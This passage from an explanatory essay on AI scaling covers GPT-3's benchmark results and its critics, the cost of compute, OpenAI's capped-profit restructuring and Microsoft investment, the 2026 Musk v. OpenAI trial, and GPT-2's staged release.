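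GPT-3 does not seem to have simply memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers searched its training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17 of them. GPT-3 also made mistakes that a child might make, such as forgetting to carry a one. Given an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it wrote a sentence using "screeghed".

Memorisation was a greater worry for the published tests. The team had tried to remove them from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining was too expensive. They rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that did not overlap with its training text. Most scores hardly moved, but two fell by about 3 points, and the researchers marked those results as doubtful.

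### How far the loss fell

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for the eight models and for six much smaller ones. The curve from the earlier experiments continued for another hundredfold increase in compute with only a slight departure, if any. This is good evidence that loss falls predictably. The result surprised even some supporters of scaling, including Gwern, who had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

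In the same essay, Gwern exaggerated the improvement. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures appear to be in different units. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Gwern took the base-2 logarithm of 10, which is 3.32. The GPT-3 figure comes from a formula in Brown and colleagues' paper, 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, where 3,640 is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. That formula almost certainly uses natural logarithms, because the 2020 compute law uses them and gives a similar loss, 1.76, for the same compute. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

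The Penn Tree Bank allows a cleaner comparison because its text predates the modern internet and so was unlikely to be in the training data. GPT-2's perplexity on it was 35.8 and GPT-3's was 20.5. The loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell by 16%, from 3.58 to 3.02.

The correction matters because people on both sides of the argument have relied on the claim that the loss halved. Gwern asked what another 30% reduction might bring if the first 50% had brought so much. That extrapolation started from an incorrect figure, though the correct one makes GPT-3's gains look more impressive relative to the reduction in loss.

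### Could people tell its news articles from real ones?

The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website and had each model write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model then judged whether each article was by a person or a machine. They were right 76% of the time about the smallest model, 55% about the model with 13 billion parameters and 52% about GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, which the researchers included to check that people were paying attention. In a repeat of the test with articles of about 500 words, accuracy for GPT-3 was again 52%.

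GPT-3 could write fluent short news stories. Only 12% of judgements correctly identified its most convincing article, which described a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written. But this fluency is little evidence that the stories were true, because the model had no information about the events in the headlines and made up the details.

### What GPT-3 could not do

Brown and colleagues listed many faults in GPT-3. It repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence in long passages. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. When asked if a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, it scored 36.5, while the best earlier result was 89.1. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, which is harder for them because they read tokens, not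 individual letters.

The researchers also doubted the method, because next-token prediction treats every token as equally important and a model that only reads text has no experience of the physical world. They concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction", meaning training on raw text alone, "is likely to hit limits". They suggested learning goals from human judgements, adding reinforcement learning and training on images as well, and developers later adopted all three. The 31 authors included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Ilya Sutskever, three of the best-known believers in scaling, but the group did not conclude that a bigger GPT-3 would be enough for general intelligence.

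### The charge that the gains were too small

The GPT-3 paper did not impress its first readers. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a May 2022 retrospective, Gwern recalled much scoffing at a model that was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed within months, once people had tried the model through OpenAI's API.

Brown and colleagues quoted a paper from April 2020 which argued that scaling was running out. It noted that doubling model size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and said that further orders of magnitude of hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 18 points a month later. The prediction was wrong, but scale was not the only reason for the improvement. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which held the earlier record, had 17 billion parameters and scored 68.0%. A version of GPT-3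 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 67.1% with no examples and 78.1% with the fill-in-the-blank format, so changing the prompt raised the score more than a sixfold increase in size had.

The pseudonymous writer nost made a more careful version of the complaint in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-3 scored 71.8% on SuperGLUE's official test, while BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which saw 32 examples per task, whereas BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 examples across the whole collection. nost replied that some tasks had only a few hundred training examples, and that BERT could also manage with very few.

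Nost concluded from this that either GPT-3 was far more capable than few-shot tests could show, or hundreds of times more parameters had added hardly any intelligence. A prompt could not settle which was true, because a language model is trained to continue a text plausibly, not to answer correctly. If the text seems to be by someone who makes mistakes, a good prediction includes mistakes. A larger model that scores better may be better at the task, or only better at guessing what the task is.

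Evidence for the more generous reading already existed when nost wrote the essay in July 2021. A paper from that March described a way to tune a model's prompt automatically. nost had not read it when writing the essay, but added a note about it when posting the essay in November. With this method, GPT-type models matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, so ordinary prompts had understated the ability of GPT-type models. PaLM's later success at the word-meaning task also supports this reading.

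### Larger models, but nothing new?

nost agreed with much of the case for scaling. The loss would continue to fall, it might fall all the way to the limit set by the randomness of language, and a model at that limit would have a large share of human abilities. The dispute was over speed. If the abilities that matter lie in the last sliver of loss, and reaching it takes another factor of 10^100 in compute, the argument has no practical consequences. Supporters thought that feasible increases would be enough mainly because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. nost thought that most of the progress had come with the smallest of the new models and that scaling up mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

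This led to several predictions, though nost no longer stood by every claim in the essay when posting it:

- Larger models would automate the routine language tasks that one could imagine automating with GPT-3.
- They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.
- Their abstract reasoning would sound better but stay weak compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

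The first has held up reasonably well. The other two look wrong as predictions about the models developers went on to build. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to the start of doctoral and professional work, and further than that in programming. He has an interest in saying so, but others can check answers in mathematics and programming, the areas where models have improved most.

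nost's predictions are harder to judge as predictions about scale alone. They were about larger versions of GPT-3, trained only to predict text, whereas the models that became good at mathematics had also gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Someone could still hold that pretraining mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and that the later training turned them into something useful.

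### Reasoning errors and the limits of text

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They had tested it with short stories that called for common sense. They openly said that they wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on the game AI Dungeon, and dropped those that got sensible replies without recording how many there were. Their examples therefore show that GPT-3 could fail badly, but not how often it did.

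Individual failures also turned out to be short-lived. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, described asking GPT-3 again about a supposed link between Donald Trump's tweets and events elsewhere. GPT-3 had once answered with nonsense about the price of krill, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. As the title suggests, someone may have corrected particular answers. An outsider could not distinguish such corrections from a real improvement, so single examples are poor evidence for either side. Gwern also objected that samples can prove the presence of knowledge in a model but not its absence, since a different prompt might have worked.

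Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the broadest criticism in October 2020. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), he compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon", which might break altitude records, but said reaching the moon would take a completely different approach. He also thought other methods made better dialogue systems. Futurism reported that he had cited tests in which the medical company Nabla found GPT-3 unfit for healthcare.

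LeCun was right that GPT-3 was a poor conversational partner and a dangerous medical adviser. His suggestion that other approaches would do better at dialogue held up for about two years, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success owed a lot to training on human judgements. Gwern described it as a somewhat improved version of a GPT-3 that followed instructions, with a more convenient web page. LeCun's main objection is to the claim that scale is nearly all that general intelligence needs, and better results from larger models cannot refute that objection. To test it, someone would have to name a task that scaled-up language models will never manage. If developers keep adding new kinds of training, supporters and critics may also disagree about whether the system that finally succeeds still counts as a scaled-up language model.

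Supporters' forecasts had a mixed record too. In 2020 Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's abilities would appear. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models, and later called this the most important mistake in the essay. Gwern also expected scale to make image models resistant to inputs designed to fool them, and to let models go on learning after release. According to Gwern's notes, by 2025 the resistance was still unproven and developers were not yet using continued learning in practice.

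### Did pretraining slow down?

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters the same month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time, and OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems from a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest, while GPT-4o, its general-purpose predecessor, solved 9.3%. o3-mini, a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, solved 87.3%.

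More pretraining had still helped, but another method had helped far more with this kind of problem. Epoch AI found in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It thought this was because OpenAI could get more from extra compute by using it in the later stages of training. It expected total training compute to rise again with later models.

None of this contradicts the claim that loss falls predictably, since a power law already implies that each improvement requires a larger increase in scale than the last. Developers do not publish the losses of their largest models, so outsiders cannot check whether loss still follows the predicted curve. The slowdown reports concern models' abilities, particularly how much ability a developer gets for its money. They count against the expectation that larger pretraining runs alone would produce general intelligence.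 Amodei rejected even the milder version of the complaint in his conversation with Patel, saying that pretraining was still producing gains, though he gave no figures.

Sutskever's change of view is more striking because he had once blamed the field's slow start on a lack of conviction. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes his account, in which the ideas already existed but people lacked data, compute and the belief that combining them would work. In November 2025 he said on Patel's podcast that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought that models generalised much worse than people. By then he was running his own company, which was looking for new methods, so he had a commercial interest too.

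### Scaling reinforcement learning

Amodei's answer is that the scaling has moved to reinforcement learning, where he sees scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. A few months before he spoke, Khatri and colleagues (2025) had published a systematic test in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

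R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. At C = M it solves 40% of the problems. With ten times as much compute it solves 56%, and with a hundred times as much it solves 59.6%. The middle of such a curve looks almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so Amodei's straight lines are compatible with it. The lines cannot continue for ever on any one test, because no score can exceed 100%.

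Khatri and colleagues found that some choices of method changed only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. With a method that scaled well, they could predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from results obtained with less compute. This extends predictability beyond pretraining. It also makes the method matter more than it seemed to in 2020, because a developer with a poor method can end up behind a rival with a better one however much it spends.

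A second uncertainty is how far reinforcement learning carries over to other tasks, since it works best when a computer can check the answer. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about checkable tasks, such as programming, and slightly less so about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel objected that people become good at both kinds of task, so the distinction suggested that models do not generalise well. Amodei replied that he already saw substantial transfer from checkable tasks to the others. He expected training on a broader range of tasks to help models generalise, as training on broader text had done for GPT-2.

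### Learning efficiency

Patel attributes to Sutton the objection that a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data. Brown and colleagues had made a related point in the GPT-3 paper, where they listed poor efficiency among the model's limitations because it is trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

Besides his comparison with evolution, Amodei replied that a trained model can take in up to a million tokens of context and adapt well to them, so it learns quickly in use even though it learned slowly in training. Patel asked why, in that case, companies were paying for practice environments that teach a model to use Slack, an office messaging program. Amodei said he could not speak for other companies, but that the aim was to make models generalise rather than to teach every skill separately.

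Brown and colleagues had been unsure whether, in few-shot learning, a model picked up a new skill from the prompt or only recognised a task from its training. They thought unscrambling words was probably new to the model and translation clearly was not. The distinction affects Amodei's reply, because recognition works only for tasks that resemble something in the training data.

A model that learns inefficiently can still become capable where data are plentiful or where a computer can generate practice problems and mark the answers. Inefficiency matters more where experience is scarce, as in most jobs that take years to learn. The objection therefore applies to the claim that scale is nearly enough for general intelligence, not to the claim about loss. But inefficiency might only make general intelligence more expensive to achieve.

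### The trend to late 2026, and who gets the credit

Scores on single tests soon reach their maximum, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's newest flagship 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The score rose about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and the newest flagship. The index alone shows no sign of the disappointment with pretraining in 2024.

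The index measures how much more capable models have become, but not why. GPT-5 set a new record even though it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so much of the improvement must have come from better methods, better data or a better division of compute. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024, and OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length later that year. The timing suggests reinforcement learning was an important cause, though other things changed in the same period.

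Earlier results are similarly hard to attribute to compute alone. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute. The choice of training text also matters. GPT-3's training data were 93% English by word count, and its few-shot translations scored 39.5 on a standard measure from Romanian into English but 21.0 from English into Romanian, although the model and compute were the same.

The best evidence for scale is still OpenAI's 2020 comparison of eight models, which held the data and method fixed. Increasing size and compute alone raised scores on two-digit addition from 2% to 100% and on general knowledge from 7% to 71%. No developer has published a similar comparison for its largest recent models. The effects of better methods and greater scale are also hard to separate in principle, because a method often shows a benefit only at large scale, and researchers need a lot of compute to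 identify such methods. Amodei's list of what matters included broad data and a suitable objective from the start, so he can count most of these improvements as scaling, while Sutskever can cite them as evidence that ideas matter.

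## Why did scaling create an urgent need for money?

Under the compute law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.050, so cutting loss by 10% takes about 8.2 times the compute (0.9^−20). Cutting it by another 10% takes 8.2 times as much again, and halving the original loss takes about a million times the original compute. A laboratory that believes in scaling and wants each model to be clearly better than the last therefore has to plan for its budget to multiply from one model to the next.

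The 2020 law has no irreducible term, so under it the loss could fall towards zero. A floor would make further reductions more expensive. In the corrected Chinchilla equation, the floor is less than 9% below the best loss for GPT-3's compute, so no amount of spending could cut that loss by a further 10%. The comparison is rough because the two equations describe different collections of text, but costs calculated from the 2020 law are probably too low.

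### The price of the next model

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's training compute but not what it cost. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that each graphics processor (GPU) performed 30 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour to rent, both plausible values for 2020. GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations would then have taken about 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $4.4 million, or $8.8 million at twice the hourly price. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or smaller experiments.

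The table applies the 2020 law to the lower estimate, assuming that the price of compute stays the same.

| Target | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's loss | 1 | $4.4 million |
| 10% lower | 8.2 | $36 million |
| 19% lower | 68 | $300 million |
| 27% lower | 556 | $2.4 billion |

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its biggest early donor, gave it $38 million in total. On these assumptions, that would have paid for GPT-3's training run several times over, but for only one run at the next step.

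OpenAI needed money urgently because its competitors did not have to wait for cheaper hardware. Corporate laboratories often belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, as Fortune (2019) pointed out, and so did not pay market rates for server time. The scaling law alone does not explain the urgency, because a laboratory could wait for prices to fall. If the price of compute halved every two years, then after about six years a laboratory could buy eight times GPT-3's compute for what GPT-3's had cost.

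Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later testified that he, Musk and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, realised in 2017 that they needed compute more than any other resource. KTVU's *Live updates*, a log of the 2026 trial over OpenAI's change of structure, records his testimony. OpenAI's funding was becoming less certain at the same time. According to OpenAI's lawyer, Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in May 2017. Musk left the board in February 2018.

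### A company with capped profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the original nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said in the announcement that the most impressive AI systems used the most compute, as well as new algorithms, and that it had decided to scale much faster than it first planned. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws only ten months later, so OpenAI gave investors a general observation about compute rather than a fitted equation.

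Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. TechCrunch calculated that a first-round investor who put in $10 million would reach the limit only after making $1 billion, and reported that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. The arrangement also let OpenAI offer employees a stake in its success, as a startup would.

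Several rules were meant to protect the mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also had to accept that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money.

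OpenAI did not yet plan to sell anything. It thought it could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, therefore had no business plan to assess and no date by which to expect a return.

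### How Microsoft came to invest

In a January 2018 email about a discount on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, chief executive Satya Nadella wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Chief technology officer Kevin Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to TechCentral.ie, which reported the emails.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, needed more persuading than the other executives. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI's successes in the video game Dota 2 and with a robotic hand did not impress him. He wanted a model that could read books, understand scientific concepts and answer questions, so that it could help with research. GPT-2 could summarise documents a little and answer some questions. OpenAI researchers trained a somewhat larger version on more data and on tasks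 closer to what Gates had described, then demonstrated it to him in Seattle in April 2019. According to Hao, the demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Nadella recalled Gates saying, "you're going to burn this billion dollars", which suggests that Gates still had doubts at some stage. The demonstration nevertheless helped OpenAI raise money based on a language model that was not yet a useful product.

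Microsoft also had its own reason to invest. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Gates on 12 June 2019, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as game-playing stunts. He had changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Because its own infrastructure was inadequate, Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce Google's BERT-Large, even though the model has only 340 million parameters and Google had published the design.

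Meanwhile, Google had had about a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott reported that Google Search had gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted to "do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer.

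The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, The Decoder reported. It is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, because Scott wrote it privately and before the deal. But much of the published copy is redacted, so he may have given other reasons too.

### The terms of the 2019 deal

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019. Microsoft (2019) listed what the two companies had agreed:

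- They would build new supercomputing technology for Azure together.
- OpenAI would move its services to Azure.
- Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising new AI technology.

OpenAI also made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, so the money that it spent on cloud computing would go back to its investor.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but said that building one "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of the technology it developed on the way to AGI. This was still a considerable change from March, when it had hoped to leave the question of returns until after AGI. Four months later, it had arranged for a partner to sell its pre-AGI technology. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API and licensed the model to Microsoft. The Microsoft terms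 later caused distrust within OpenAI.

The joint supercomputer was ready by 19 May 2020, when The Next Web published *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). Microsoft built it exclusively for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores. At the speed assumed above, the whole machine could have trained GPT-3 in about 12 days. Hao reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all of the machine's chips for that model.

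Scott compared the project to Formula 1, where technology developed for racing eventually reaches ordinary cars. Building for OpenAI would provide the kind of experience he had found lacking a year earlier, and it would improve Azure for Microsoft's other customers. Microsoft could therefore gain from the investment even if OpenAI never sold a product.

GPT-3's final training run probably cost less than 1% of Microsoft's $1 billion, leaving the rest for research and further models. But judging by the table, even the full $1 billion could not have paid for a third successive 10% cut in loss at 2020 prices.

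### What Musk v. OpenAI added

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

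Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged this by pointing out that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman did not know the figure, but replied that he could not have done anything to get much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. That is roughly the value of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets today. Altman was defending the decision by its outcome, which does not show that donors would have refused in 2019.

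Musk himself accepted much of the case for outside capital. KTVU reports that he did not consider Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021 a breach of the charity's purpose. He said he had been open to a for-profit arm as long as it served the nonprofit. He complained that by 2023 most of the nonprofit's value had moved to the for-profit company.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit company that he controlled. Altman testified that Musk had at first asked for 90% of the shares, and always for a majority. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, traces the dispute to the founders' decision that they needed a for-profit entity to attract staff and raise large sums. The founders seem to have disagreed more about control and how to divide the proceeds than about the need for capital.

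The cost of compute was one possible motive for choosing a for-profit structure, and personal gain was another. Musk's lawyers read out a journal entry from August 2017 in which Brockman noted that the plan could make him worth $1 billion. Brockman testified that he had wanted fair compensation. His stake is now worth about $30 billion. A for-profit company could both pay for computers and make its founders rich, so it is unclear from their choice of structure how much each reason mattered.

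The exhibits also showed that Microsoft had foreseen trouble. In March 2018, after hearing about OpenAI's commercial plans, Scott wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become closed and profit-making. GeekWire cautioned that Musk's side had chosen the documents released at that stage and that the record was partial. It also reported that Scott testified he had only been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching.

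Scott testified that Microsoft had invested without expecting a profit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes another exhibit, which showed that by early 2023, when Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, it was aiming for a $92 billion return. Both can be true, because the planning documents date from more than three years after the first deal, just after the launch of ChatGPT. Microsoft may have first invested to gain technical experience and only later needed the investment to make a profit.

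On 18 May 2026 all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury decided in about 90 minutes that Musk had known of the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

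The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or whether it could have raised the money another way. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. His company xAI has an appeal against OpenAI there, but it concerns a separate case about trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

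### Did scaling require products, or only capital?

Training a model requires chips and electricity, but who pays for them doesn't affect the model. The case for products therefore depends on whether anyone would have funded the training without expecting something to sell.

Donors might have paid for the first few steps of scaling. In October 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Fortune (2019) compared this with United Way, a large American charity, which raised $4.6 billion a year. A charity could therefore raise $1 billion, though OpenAI had not raised that much in donations. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said the nonprofit had grown from $60 million. Reports of a $1 billion endowment appear to date from the launch in 2015, when, according to Brockman, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion instead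 of the $100 million Altman had planned.

Donations became less realistic as the cost of each step in scaling rose. By early 2023, Microsoft alone had put almost three times United Way's annual income into OpenAI. A donor rich enough to pay such sums might also want control, as Musk had.

Public money was an alternative in principle, because governments pay for particle accelerators and national supercomputers that cost billions and do not usually expect a product in return. But public projects often take years to approve, which would have suited a laboratory trying to catch Google less well than one that could wait for cheaper hardware. A government would probably also have wanted a say in who could use the results.

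A rich parent company could have paid at once, as Google did for DeepMind. Musk proposed a similar arrangement in early 2018, with Tesla taking over OpenAI's work. Brockman testified that he disliked the idea because the research would be secret and might be absorbed into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He also pointed out that Tesla had a different mission. A parent company can fund a laboratory for years without revenue, but it can also direct the work towards its own products. Scott's email described this happening at Google, where BERT was improving search while Microsoft was still trying to reproduce the model.

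OpenAI also considered stranger options. Gold and Delouya mention a cryptocurrency among the fundraising ideas that came out at the trial.

The 2019 deal is the best evidence that scaling did not immediately require products, since OpenAI raised $1 billion before it had any. But it had to promise Microsoft a commercial role, which made later sales more likely. Even a need for revenue did not determine how widely OpenAI had to make its models available, because licensing a model to one partner is very different from releasing it to the public.

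Describing the industry in 2026, Amodei told Patel that a company which used all its compute for training and served no customers would be unable to raise money or buy more compute the following year. His argument is persuasive for independent companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, but weaker for OpenAI in 2019, when a single large investor was enough to fund it.

### The risk of buying compute too early

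Revenue does not remove the financial risk, because companies have to commit to compute long before they know what they will earn. Amodei illustrated this to Patel in February 2026 with Anthropic's own growth. Its annualised revenue had risen roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later.

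Data centres take one or two years to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to choose its capacity for 2027 in advance. Amodei said that if it committed itself to $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, it would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion. Revenue would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

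Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be only a year or two away. He argued that someone who expected that should want to buy far more compute. Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would follow. New medicines, for example, would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval. If Anthropic bought compute for mid-2027 and the geniuses did not arrive until mid-2028, he said, the company would go out of business before it could use them.

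A company with profitable models can still run short of cash while training costs are growing. In Amodei's simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion on training its successor, so it loses $7 billion. Investors have to cover the loss, and look at current sales when deciding whether the next model is worth paying for.

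Buying too little compute is a smaller mistake than buying too much. The company can't meet all the demand and may have to take capacity away from research, but it earns a profit. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough to benefit from strong growth, though not from another full tenfold increase. He also accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risks, but he was defending his company's lower spending, so his judgement of them deserves some caution.

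Those competitors also face different risks. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported Amodei's remarks alongside the 2026 capital spending plans of much larger companies. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion. These companies can cover losses from a bad forecast with income from shopping, advertising or cloud services. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to sell more access to their models or find investors willing to cover the loss.

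## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2 and then sell access to GPT-3?

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. In 2020 it kept GPT-3's parameters to itself and charged people to use the model through an API. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse both times, but by 2020 it also had an expensive research programme to pay for.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt in a matching style, often for a page or more. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the web pages used for training.

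OpenAI said it worried that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a language model would make it cheaper. GPT-2 still needed supervision, however. Only about half its samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it could do much worse on technical ones.

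OpenAI expected performance to keep rising with more compute and data, so it withheld GPT-2 partly as practice for later models. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Biologists and computer security researchers had long argued over what was safe to publish, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to start doing the same. It knew that some groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

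In February the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it switched to what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions until it reached the full one.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published or shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and private access to the two largest for selected partners |
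| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon others might publish something similar, what legitimate uses people had for the model, and any signs of abuse. It judged the second version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the second version.

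### Other groups copied the model, and some copied the caution

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. None had published a full-size version, but graduate students at Brown University trained one on computers that Google lent to researchers for free, and published it later that month. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters and published its code. One of the Brown students later said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2.

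OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 affected what other developers published more than what they could build. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release its large conversational model. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of Grover, a model that wrote news articles. OpenAI concluded in August that coordination between developers was difficult but possible.

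OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Larger models were already available from other developers, so withholding it any longer would have protected very little. OpenAI had kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Credible text that was hard to detect

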